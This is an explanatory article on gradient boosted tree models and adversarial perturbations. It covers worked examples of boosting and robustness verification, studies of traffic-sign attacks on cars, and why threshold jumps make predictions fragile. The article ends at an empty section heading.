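# Adversarial perturbations of gradient boosted tree models and their robustness in safety-critical uses

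## What is a gradient boosted tree model, and what counts as an adversarial perturbation?

A gradient boosted tree model, or boosted model for short, is a machine learning model that makes a prediction by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Analysts and engineers use boosted models mostly on tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as bank transactions, patient records or factory sensor logs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the prediction wrong. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show a boosted model that misclassified an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 30 km/h sign after a barely visible change to the picture. Where a prediction feeds into a medical, industrial or transport decision, such a mistake could hurt someone, so it matters how small a change can cause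 one and whether anyone can prove that no change below a given size will.

### Trees and scores

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature of the input, such as a temperature or the brightness of one pixel, with a fixed number called the threshold. Inputs below the threshold go left and all others go right, to another node or to a leaf. Each leaf holds a number called the leaf value, and the tree outputs the value of the leaf the input reaches. Some trees test several features in one node, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that ensembles seldom use them, partly because building them takes a lot of computation.

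A boosted model passes the input through every tree and adds up the leaf values to get a score. With two classes, the model predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With more classes, each class has its own group of trees, and the model predicts the class with the largest sum. For example, if the sums for three traffic signs are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4, the model predicts the first sign, which leads the second by 0.3. If the task is to predict a quantity instead of a class, the sum is the prediction.

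### Boosting, round by round

XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that finding the best set of trees all at once is intractable, so training adds one tree at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Each new tree fits the error left by the earlier trees. An invented example with six pumps, three of them faulty, is small enough to follow by hand.

| Pump | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Target | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
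|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | −1 (healthy) | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| B | 62 | 7 | +1 (faulty) | −0.25 | +0.375 |
| C | 64 | 3 | −1 (healthy) | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| D | 66 | 3 | −1 (healthy) | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| E | 78 | 2 | +1 (faulty) | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| F | 82 | 3 | +1 (faulty) | +0.5 | +0.375 |

Every score starts at 0, and the error is the squared difference between target and score, so the total error starts at 6. Each tree in this example has one node and two leaves. The training program tries every useful threshold on both features and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. In the first round that is a temperature of 72 °C, halfway between pumps D and E. The four cooler pumps have an average target of −0.5, and the two hotter ones an average of +1. Boosting multiplies these averages by a learning rate, a number below 1 that lets each tree correct only part of the error.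 With a learning rate of 0.5, the leaf values are −0.25 and +0.5. The score for pump B, which is cool but shakes badly, still has the wrong sign.

The second tree fits the remaining errors (target minus score), which are −0.75 for the three healthy pumps, +0.5 for E and F, and +1.25 for B. The best split is now at a vibration of 5 mm/s, with only B above it. The other five pumps have an average error of −0.25. Halving each group's average error gives leaf values of −0.125 below the threshold and +0.625 above it, and all six pumps' scores now have the right sign. The total squared error fell from 6 to 3.75 after the first tree and to about 2.34 after the second. A real training run would continue, often for hundreds of rounds. Lower learning rates need more rounds but tend to give better predictions on new data.

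If a new pump reads 73 °C and 4 mm/s, the first tree outputs +0.5 because 73 is not below 72, and the second outputs −0.125 because 4 is below 5. The score is the sum, +0.375, so the model predicts a fault.

Practical libraries do the same with other measures of error. For each training example, XGBoost computes the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to the score. G is the sum of the first derivatives over the examples in a leaf, and H is the sum of the second. The best leaf value is −G/(H + λ), where λ is a penalty that pulls leaf values towards zero. With squared error and λ = 0, this is the average remaining error, as in the pump example. The library ranks candidate splits by their gain, which is the reduction in the overall objective minus a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. Without penalties, the first-round split on temperature has a gain of 3, compared with 1.2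 for a split on vibration at 5 mm/s. For two classes, the usual measure of error is the logistic loss, under which a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

A random forest, the other common kind of tree ensemble, builds its trees differently during training, but the trained model is also a sum of trees. Much of the research on attacking and verifying such sums therefore applies to both random forests and gradient boosted models.

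### XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard implementations of gradient boosted trees in research on tabular data, according to *PaGNet* (2026), a study of corporate tax forecasting. XGBoost penalises complexity and is designed to handle large and incomplete datasets. LightGBM groups feature values into bins before it looks for thresholds, which makes it fast on large tables. CatBoost specialises in categorical features, such as postcode or product type, which it converts to numbers using statistics of the target.

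Boosted models no longer lead the accuracy rankings. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, can predict on a new table without further training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest of these, including its own model, now rank well ahead of tuned boosted trees on two broad benchmarks. Still, *TabFM* (Kong and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper that presents one of the rival models, states that learning from tables relies primarily on tree ensembles, most prominently boosted ones. It attributes this to threshold splits, which cope well with mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales.

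Boosted trees are also chosen because they train quickly. In *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), XGBoost with default settings trained in about two seconds per thousand rows. The banking study *Beyond Churn* (2026) chose XGBoost partly because it trains quickly on ordinary processors and needs no special treatment for missing values. How well boosted trees compare with other models depends on the data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared untuned models on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, and neural networks and an early foundation model on about a third each. Boosted trees did best where feature values were heavily skewed. *Beyond IID* (Purucker and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned trees and tuned neural networks outperformed the foundation models of mid-2026 on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on predictions for groups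 absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The newest foundation models have narrowed that gap, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks tuned neural networks, not boosted trees, first on such data. Accuracy alone is therefore a weaker reason to choose a boosted model than it was two years ago, though a team may well choose one for speed and simplicity.

### Adversarial perturbations, noise and tampering

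If someone alters the temperature reading of the pump that reads 73 °C and 4 mm/s to 71.9 °C, the first tree's output changes from +0.5 to −0.25, the score drops to −0.375 and the model predicts a healthy pump, although the pump is as faulty as before. This change is an adversarial perturbation because it is small, was chosen for its effect on the prediction, and leaves the true answer the same. The size of the change has to be limited because a large enough change can alter the true answer. For example, enough repainting turns an 80 sign into a 30 sign, and the correct prediction then changes too.

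Random noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation, but nobody chooses it. The same is true of many sensor faults, such as drift or bias, which have physical causes. If noise changes both pump readings by up to 1.1 in either direction, in steps of 0.1, and every combination is equally likely, then 21 of the 529 combinations flip the prediction, or about 4%. An attacker who can make the same changes can choose one of those 21 and succeed every time. A test with random noise can therefore give a reassuring result for a model that is easy to attack.

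Poisoning means tampering with the training data, which changes the model itself, whereas an adversarial perturbation alters only the input at prediction time. If someone relabels pump B as healthy before training, temperature alone separates the two classes, and both trees split on it at 72 °C. The model then gives pump B a score of −0.75, a confident "healthy" prediction, even though its readings are unaltered.

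### Four ways to measure a change

Whether a change is "small" depends on the measure. Researchers mostly use four measures, and Kantchelian and colleagues computed results for all of them. The table shows each measure for two changes to a picture. The first changes one pixel by +3 and another by −4, and the second changes four pixels by +3 each.

| Measure | Calculation | Changes of +3 and −4 | Four changes of +3 |
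|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed (L0) | count the changes | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of changes (L1) | add their sizes, ignoring sign | 7 | 12 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 6 |
| Largest change (L∞) | take the biggest | 4 | 3 |

The second alteration is larger by the first three measures and smaller by the last. An attacker who must change few features may change those few by a lot. One who must keep the largest change small will spread tiny changes over many features, as in the traffic sign example, where no pixel value moved by more than 3 on a scale of 256. A measure can also reflect how hard each change is for the attacker. A spammer, for instance, wants the easiest rewording that gets a message past the filter, and may find some words harder to give up than others.

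L∞ measures the largest change to any one feature. If every feature is either 0 or 1, this value is 1 for any perturbation, whether it alters one feature or a hundred. When features have different units, such as degrees and millimetres per second, a single limit makes sense only after someone has put them on a common scale or decided how much an attacker could plausibly change each one. Pixels already share a scale, which is one reason so much of this research uses images.

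### Robustness of one input and of many

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. Unless another measure is named, it applies to each feature separately, so every feature may change by up to ε at the same time. A model is locally robust at an input if no change within the budget flips its prediction. For a model that predicts a quantity, Einziger and colleagues instead require the output to change by no more than a second limit, δ.

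For the pump at 73 °C and 4 mm/s, a budget of 1 in each feature's own unit keeps the temperature between 72 and 74, so the first tree always gives +0.5. The second tree gives −0.125 at worst, so the score cannot fall below +0.375, and local robustness holds. This argument is a proof that covers every reading in the range without testing them one by one. With a budget of 1.1 the property fails, because the temperature can then fall to 71.9 °C. If the sensor reports tenths of a degree, 1.1 is the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that flips the prediction for this input. In general, one finds it by minimising the distance between the original input and an altered one that receives a different prediction.

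These facts concern single inputs, but a model has to handle many. The verified share, ρ, is the fraction of a set of inputs that have been proved locally robust. Accuracy under attack is the fraction that the model classifies correctly both before and after a particular attack within the budget. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust, and the verified inputs that are correctly classified give a lower bound. Suppose that a model classifies 95 of 100 test inputs correctly and that an attack flips 25 of those, which leaves an accuracy under attack of 70%. If verification succeeds for 62 inputs, 60 of them correctly classified, then between 60 and 70 of the 100 inputs are both correctly classified and robust. The status of the ten in between is unknown, because a better attack might flip them and a longer computation might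 prove them robust.

The verified share in this example is 62% rather than 60% because the definition doesn't depend on the true label. A model can be robust at an input it misclassifies. For example, a model that classifies every pump as healthy would have a verified share of 100% for any budget, but it would be useless. The verified share therefore needs to be reported with ordinary accuracy, and it means little without the budget and the set of inputs.

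### What the attacker knows

Some attackers have the whole model, for example because they copied the model file from a device. They can see the structure of every tree, every threshold and every leaf value. Others can only query the model by submitting inputs and observing the output, which may be a score or just the predicted class. In the pump example, an attacker with the file can read off the 72 °C threshold without any queries. An attacker without the file could lower the reading by a tenth of a degree at a time and would see the prediction flip at the eleventh step. This search is easy with two features, but with hundreds of features and hundreds of trees it takes far longer, and an operator may notice it or limit the number of queries.

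A failed query attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation that flips the prediction. Kantchelian and colleagues put no limit on what the attacker knows, because they wanted to measure the robustness of the model itself. They compute the smallest perturbation that flips a given prediction, so no attacker can flip it with a smaller change, however much they know about the model.

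## What does the traffic-sign example show?

Einziger and colleagues found the misread 80 km/h sign while testing a program that proves whether boosted models are robust. They trained the models to sort road signs into 43 classes, using the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public set of about 50,000 colour photographs. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so a model receives 3,072 numbers. The models had 20 to 100 trees and a maximum depth of 3 to 20, where depth is the number of comparisons between the top of a tree and its lowest leaf. Their accuracy ranged from 90% to 96.86%.

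### Two flips and 860 pictures

The change that made the 80 km/h sign read as 30 moved no colour value by more than 3, about 1% of the scale. A change within the same limit made a "turn left" sign read as "ahead only".

Both flips are counter-examples from a larger test. The researchers drew 20 pictures at random from each class, 860 in all, and used budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For each picture, a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions) searched for a change within the budget that would give the picture a different label. It had ten minutes to find one or prove that none exists.

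| Outcome | Share of pictures | Number out of 860 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 78–88% | about 671–757 |
| Counter-example found | 10–22% | about 86–189 |
| No answer within ten minutes | about 1% | about 9 |

The ranges cover several models, and the paper does not report the three budgets separately, so the spread may come from differences between models or between budgets. The figures also weight every class of sign equally, although drivers meet some signs far more often than others. They therefore don't measure the risk on an ordinary drive, but they do show that an accurate model can still be fragile. The most accurate model misread about 3 in 100 unaltered signs, yet the solver found counter-examples for at least about 10 in 100 pictures in every case.

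### What a proof covers

If the solver proves a sign robust for a budget of 3, no combination of changes of up to 3 to the colour values can alter its label. Each of the 3,072 values can stay the same or move up or down by 1, 2 or 3, which gives seven possibilities per value. The proof covers up to 7^3072 pictures, a number with about 2,600 digits.

The guarantee covers only one stored picture, however. If the car moves half a metre closer and the camera takes another photograph, the sign will be slightly larger in it. A pixel at the edge of the sign's red ring may turn from red to white, which can change its green and blue values by 100 or more. The new photograph lies far outside the proved range and needs its own proof. The same is true of a photograph of the same sign with a shadow or a sticker on it.

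A counter-example likewise shows only that at least one picture within the perturbation budget changes the label, not how many do, so the model might still label the sign correctly through years of ordinary camera noise.

### From stored pixels to a road sign

All 860 pictures came from the training set. Training raises the score of the correct class on these pictures, so their classifications are probably harder to flip than those of pictures outside the set. The robust share could well be lower than 78–88% on new signs, but the study did not measure it.

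The solver also changed stored pixel values rather than a physical sign. An attacker at the roadside cannot set pixels one by one. Daylight, the camera and the reduction to 32 by 32 pixels all alter colour values, often by far more than 3, and would wipe out most patterns that faint. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that physical attacks therefore usually need much larger changes than digital ones. To make such small changes directly, an attacker would need access to the car's electronics between the camera and the model. Someone with that access could probably send the car a false speed limit without altering the image.

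The German example is good evidence about how boosted models behave but weak evidence about any vehicle on the road, because Einziger and colleagues built the models for their study and no car used them. Boosting has been used in computer vision before, as in Viola and Jones's 2001 object detector, which their paper cites. But current sign readers appear to use neural networks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes commercial systems, which are closed products, as neural networks. *Rogue Signs* (2018), an early study of physical attacks, already expected the vision systems of automated cars to use them. None of these studies identifies a production car that reads signs with boosted trees. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so one could exist, but there is no evidence of it.

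### Stickers, printed signs and infrared light

Researchers have aimed their physical attacks at neural networks because cars seem to rely on them. According to *The Outline of Deception*, Eykholt and colleagues were the first to do this. They misled a recognition system by putting printed black and white stickers on real signs. To make the stickers work outdoors, they optimised the pattern over a range of physically plausible conditions instead of a single picture.

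Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked a production car. They had no access to the inner workings of its sign reader, so they trained their own neural network on the speed-limit pictures from the same German dataset and designed altered signs to fool it. Each design had to work despite random changes in brightness, perspective and size, and the alterations had to be grey, to pass for wear or sun damage. The team showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from different angles at 7 to 15 metres, and kept roughly 100 that fooled a second network in more than 90% of the usable views. They then chose a smaller set by hand, printed it at full size and drove the car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h.

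About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. That figure includes signs that froze the sign reader for about a minute. The printed designs had already passed two rounds of selection, so a typical design would do much worse. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can make a real car misread one speed limit as another without knowing how its software works.

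Claims Journal (2020) reported that technicians at the security company McAfee fooled an older Tesla with a much cruder change, a strip of tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The car read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control accelerated until the researcher at the wheel slowed it down. Mobileye, which made the camera system, told CBS News that the altered sign could trick human drivers too. If so, the tape is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial perturbation, which a person would still classify correctly. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. The tape did not fool newer Teslas, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*.

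An attack's success against one car is weak evidence that it will work on others. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on four commercial cars, and 28 of the 30 combinations they tested failed. One likely reason is that commercial systems memorise a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed in nearly every frame as the car approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one brief detection may be enough. The team did not test attacks that make one genuine sign read as another, as happened with the 80 km/h sign, so their results don't show how current cars would handle that case.

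Fake signs have since worked far better on commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that sign-recognition systems label as traffic signs. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures, ten times for each scenario, and cleared the memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. About a fifth of the 121 people surveyed about such pictures thought they were looking at a real sign. A perturbation budget does not apply to these pictures because they are not small changes to an existing image.

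Two experiments tested models on their own rather than in a car. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and could switch them on remotely. They report high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary neural networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the researchers' defence did so in 12 of 16. The sample is small, and the bars were designed against other networks, so an attacker with access to the defended ones might do better.

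The bars also show that a per-pixel budget can describe a physical attack poorly. They covered only about 19% of the sign, but a dark bar on a white background can change a colour value by more than 200. A proof for a budget of 3 does not cover such a change, and a budget of 200 would allow an attacker to repaint the whole sign.

### What the car does with the label

A misread sign is dangerous only if the car or the driver acts on it. In many cars the sign reader feeds a display and a warning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, the system that helps drivers in the EU keep to the limit. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 80 km/h and its system reads the 80 sign as 30. If the car uses sound warnings, the warning must start after three seconds and last no more than five. With cruise control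 on, the system must either warn the driver or try to slow the car, for example by reducing engine power. Reducing power would slow the car gradually, which is safer than sudden braking, though the driver behind would have no reason to expect it.

Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, because an automated car that obeys the limit might brake hard. They demonstrated unnecessary stops only in simulation, with a fake stop sign. The simulated car stopped for their picture in all ten runs and never stopped for the older pictures they compared it with. The older pictures worked only at short range. In a separate outdoor comparison, one of them was effective from about 15 metres and the new picture from as far as 30. At 80 km/h a car covers 15 metres in about 0.7 seconds, which leaves little time for a false label to affect its driving.

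The opposite mistake, a 30 sign read as 80, would be worse in a residential street. A car at 80 km/h has about seven times the kinetic energy it has at 30, so it needs much more distance to stop. Einziger and colleagues do not show this flip, but the McAfee test produced the same kind of error, and the car accelerated. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compares label changes that would make a car brake, accelerate or ignore a stop sign. Getting a stop sign read as a speed limit was the most difficult, probably because the two signs look so different, whereas an 80 and a 30 differ in only a few strokes of one digit.

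The second flip in the German example, from "turn left" to "ahead only", would probably have no effect in most cars with driver assistance. Morgulis and colleagues noted in 2019 that most commercial systems could read only speed limits, and one of the two cars Ma's team tested could not detect stop signs. A self-driving car that obeyed such signs could continue straight into a closed road or oncoming traffic, but it would normally crash only if its map and obstacle detection also failed.

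### Frames, maps and drivers

A camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, and the software can require several frames to agree. If random noise made the software misread one frame in five, independently of the others, then at least three of five frames would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Voting would also hinder a change to one stored picture, like those in the German example, because the next frame has different pixel values. A sticker is present in every frame, so the errors it causes tend to repeat and voting helps much less. Some systems also require very little agreement. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes a Mobileye driver-assistance unit that accepted a projected sign after a tenth of a second.

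Other parts of a driving system can still compensate for the mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made a model miss more than 70% of its targets without any effect on how the complete system drove. The complete system also tracked objects over time and planned its movements, so a wrong output from one model did not necessarily affect the driving.

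Software can use a map as an independent check on the camera and detect a conflict if, for example, the map gives a limit of 80 and the camera reads 30. It cannot resolve the conflict by always choosing the map, because roadworks often lower a limit before anyone updates the data. The EU regulation describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and current maps as the state of the art, but gives numerical road signs precedence over all other information in the vehicle. A system that follows this rule could let a misread sign override a correct map. Many cars may not compare the camera's reading with a map at all, since Wang and colleagues found no evidence of map use for 12 of the 13 brands they examined.

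The remaining safeguard is the driver, who is still responsible under the EU rules and can switch the speed assistance off. This safeguard worked in the McAfee test, but the driver was a researcher who knew what to expect. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites an attack in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before the driver could react. A driver usually has more time to respond to a wrong speed limit, but may not if the car brakes suddenly in dense traffic.

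Drivers already have to correct ordinary mistakes by speed-limit systems. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found that the MG ZS displayed the wrong limit one time in four (Hyde, *Speed limit warning fail*, 2026). When a Belgian road-safety group drove about 400 km with Tesla's supervised self-driving system, the car recognised 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50, and it exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches (Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). Nobody had tampered with those signs. A perfectly robust sign reader would not have prevented the error, because the car read the signs correctly and the fault lay somewhere between the reader's label and the displayed limit.

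A speed assistance system passes the EU's approval test if it determines the correct limit for at least 90% of the total test distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. The regulation states that drivers will meet vandalised and manipulated signs, but its performance requirements apply only to signs without significant damage and in clear view. A car can therefore pass without any evidence of how it handles a sign that someone has altered to make it misread the limit.

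## Why can so small a change flip the prediction?

The score of a boosted tree model stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. If an input lies close to several thresholds, a small change can carry it across all of them, and the jumps add up. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the training program chooses thresholds by how well they sort the training examples, not by how far they are from those examples.

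### Boxes with a constant score

Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region made up of the inputs that reach it. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so it lies in the overlap of those leaves' regions, which is also a box. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) explain in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* that the prediction cannot change inside this box, because every input in it reaches the same leaves. A boosted model therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of boxes, each with a single score. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) contrasts this with neural networks, whose decision boundaries are continuous.

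Four trees with one split each are enough to show how a flip happens. They classify an imaginary picture that has only three pixels.

| Tree | Test | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First pixel is at least 99.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Second pixel is below 60.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Third pixel is at least 150 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | First pixel is at least 98.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

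A picture with pixel values of 101, 58 and 200 passes all four tests, so its score is 1.3 and the model predicts the positive class. The same is true of every picture with a first pixel of at least 100, a second of at most 60 and a third of at least 150. These roughly one million pictures form one box. The four thresholds create 12 boxes, and the next table gives the scores of the six in which the third pixel is at least 150.

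| | Second pixel 60 or less | Second pixel 61 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel 100 or more | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| First pixel 99 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| First pixel 98 or less | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Lowering the first pixel from 101 to 98 crosses two thresholds and reduces the score by 1.2, to 0.1. Raising the second pixel from 58 to 61 crosses one threshold and reduces the score by 0.6, to 0.7. Neither change flips the prediction by itself, but together they bring the score down to −0.5 and flip it, although no pixel has moved by more than 3.

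With whole-number changes of at most 2, the first pixel can fall to 99 and cross one threshold, but the second can rise only to 60, which crosses none. The lowest possible score is 0.5, so the model is locally robust at this picture for a budget of 2, and the minimal adversarial perturbation has size 3.

This calculation is easy because each tree tests only one pixel, so the worst value for each pixel doesn't depend on the others. One can minimize each pixel's contribution separately and add the results to get the lowest score. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this shortcut to compute the exact lowest score for any model made of one-split trees. The shortcut fails for deeper trees, where the effect of crossing one threshold can depend on the values of other features.

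The flat stretches between thresholds can make a boosted model look safer than it is. In the example, changing any one pixel by 1 leaves the score at exactly 1.3. An attacker who makes tiny trial changes to see which way the score moves learns nothing, even though a flip is only 3 units away. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes this effect in an XGBoost model for cybersecurity data. The model's accuracy barely fell under an attack that estimates slopes from small trial changes, because the estimated slopes were close to zero. The paper treats the apparent robustness as an artefact of the attack.

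### Why thresholds end up close to the data

In the pump example, the first tree splits at 72 °C, halfway between pump D at 66 °C and pump E at 78 °C. A threshold of 67 or 77 °C would sort the six pumps the same way, with the same gain of 3. All thresholds between two neighbouring training values are equivalent on the training data, as *ArborEnum* (2026) notes for decision trees with continuous features. They may not be equivalent on new inputs, as the thesis *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out. For the new pump that reads 73 °C and 4 mm/s, the model predicts "faulty" with a threshold of 72 °C and "healthy" with a threshold of 77 °C. Training programs usually take the midpoint, which *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes as a compromise.

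The midpoint is as far as possible from the two values on either side, but the program doesn't favor splits with a wide gap, because the gain depends only on which examples go left and which go right. If pump D had read 71.9 °C and pump E 72.1 °C, the order of the pumps would be unchanged, so the best split would still be at 72 °C with a gain of 3, and all the leaf values would stay the same. But a change of 0.1 °C would now flip the prediction for pump D, instead of 6 °C.

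The gaps between neighboring training values also tend to narrow as the training set grows. Among tens of thousands of photographs, almost every brightness from 0 to 255 probably occurs at any given pixel. A threshold near the top of a tree, where most of the photographs have not yet been separated, will then be only half a unit from the brightness of some of them.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with ten points, each with two features. A split on the second feature classifies eight of the points correctly, an accuracy of 0.8. But all ten points lie so close to the threshold that a change within the attacker's budget can move any of them across it. An attacker can reduce the accuracy to 0 by pushing the eight correct points across and leaving the two misclassified points where they are. A split on the first feature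 keeps an accuracy of at least 0.7 under any attack within the same budget, because seven points lie on the correct side and too far from the threshold to cross it.

An ordinary training program would choose the split with an accuracy of 0.8, which is the better choice on unaltered data. The drawing shows that a single threshold can cause the fragility, even in a small, simple model. But Chen and colleagues arranged the points to make the contrast as sharp as possible, so the drawing isn't evidence of how often real data look like this. Their remedy is to compare splits by their worst-case gain, which would favour the split on the first feature.

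### How small jumps add up

The outputs in the four-tree example are large, so two changed pixels are enough. In practice, a low learning rate keeps each tree's output small, so crossing one threshold seldom matters much. But a model has many thresholds. A tree of depth 8 can have up to 255, so 100 such trees can have up to 25,500. If each useful crossing lowers the score by 0.05, an attacker needs 27 of them to turn a score of 1.3 negative. In a road-sign picture, these crossings can come from any of the 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 3 lets the attacker change them all at once.

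A single change may also affect several trees. Zhang and colleagues point out that models trained on images are likely to repeat thresholds, because pixels take only 256 values. Moving one pixel's value across a repeated threshold can change the output of every tree that uses it.

With more than two classes, the attacker benefits from jumps in both directions. If the sums for two traffic signs are 1.2 and 0.9, lowering the first by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 is enough to put the second ahead.

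Because the model adds up many trees, random noise also does much less harm than a chosen change of the same size. Suppose a small change can move the output of each of 100 trees up or down by 0.05. If the directions are random and independent, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.5. An attacker who can move all 100 outputs down lowers the score by 5. Real trees share features, so the directions are neither fully independent nor fully under the attacker's control, but the difference still grows with the number of trees.

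An altered input may reach a combination of leaves that never occurred in training. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, counted the possible combinations for small XGBoost models of California house prices. The dataset has eight features and 20,600 examples.

| Trees (depth at most 5) | Possible combinations of leaves |
|---|---|
| 6 | 62,248 |
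| 7 | 173,826 |
| 8 | 385,214 |

Each training example reaches only one combination of leaves, so with eight trees at least 94% of the combinations contain no training data. The model still scores each of these empty combinations by adding up leaf values fitted to other examples, but there was no training example to check the total against.

Devos and colleagues suspect that adversarial perturbations exploit these empty combinations. To test this, they matched each input to the training example with the same predicted class whose leaves were most similar, then counted the trees in which the two reached different leaves. They treated a high count as a sign that the input was adversarial. Across eight datasets and three kinds of tree ensemble, this count separated adversarial inputs from normal ones better overall than the four methods they compared it with, so adversarial inputs do tend to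 reach unusual combinations of leaves. But empty combinations can't be the only cause of flips. In the ten-point illustration, the single split creates two regions that both contain training data, and an attacker can still flip every correct prediction.

### A high score can be close to the boundary

The four-tree model shows that a prediction with a high score can still be easy to flip.

| Pixel values | Score | Smallest change that flips the prediction |
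|---|---|---|
| 101, 58, 200 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 150, 61, 200 | 0.7 | 51 |

The second picture has a lower score because it fails the test on the second pixel, but it is far from the thresholds that would flip its prediction. An attacker would have to lower the first pixel from 150 to 99 or the third from 200 to 149.

In their second image test, which used handwritten digits, Einziger and colleagues found a picture that their model classified as a "1" with 95% confidence. After changes of at most 3 on the 256-value scale, the model classified it as a "7" with 90% confidence, so the altered picture was not a borderline case. If the model turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the sum for "1" was at least 2.9 ahead of the sum for "7" before the change and at least 2.2 behind it afterwards, a shift of at least 5.1. Einziger and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence does not indicate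 its robustness.

In some other models, the score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, so an input with a score of 1.3 is at least 1.3/L away from the boundary. A sum of trees has no such limit, because its score jumps by a fixed amount however small the change in input that crosses a threshold.

The ordinary training loss also depends on an example's score, not on its distance from the nearest input that flips the prediction. Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, which for a correctly classified example is e to the power of minus the size of the score. An example with a score of 1.3 adds 0.27 to the total whether the nearest flip is 3 units away or 50. Raising scores lowers the loss, but moving the boundary away from an example whose score stays the same does not. In a small illustration, Andriushchenko and Hein show ordinary boosted models that classify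 every training point correctly but have boundaries very close to some of the points. Their robustly trained models also classify every point correctly, with a much wider gap, so at least on such simple data, the narrow gap was not necessary for accuracy.

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) makes the same distinction for neural networks. Researchers conventionally measure the margin in the output, but only a margin in the input guarantees that small changes cannot flip the label. The output score ensures an input margin if it stays on the correct side at every point within the budget, not just at the original input. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) therefore aims for high scores at all the perturbed points as well as at the training examples.

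Low confidence can still be a warning sign, but an attacker who can change the input slightly more can avoid it. Devos and colleagues tested this on phoneme, a dataset with five features. For the smallest perturbations that flipped the prediction, the models gave the wrong class an average probability of about 66%. For perturbations five times the median size of the smallest ones, the average rose to 99.6%. That is higher than the 99.2% average for their predictions on normal inputs, so a system that sent uncertain cases to a person for checking would have passed most of these attacks.

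### When a flip is not a mistake

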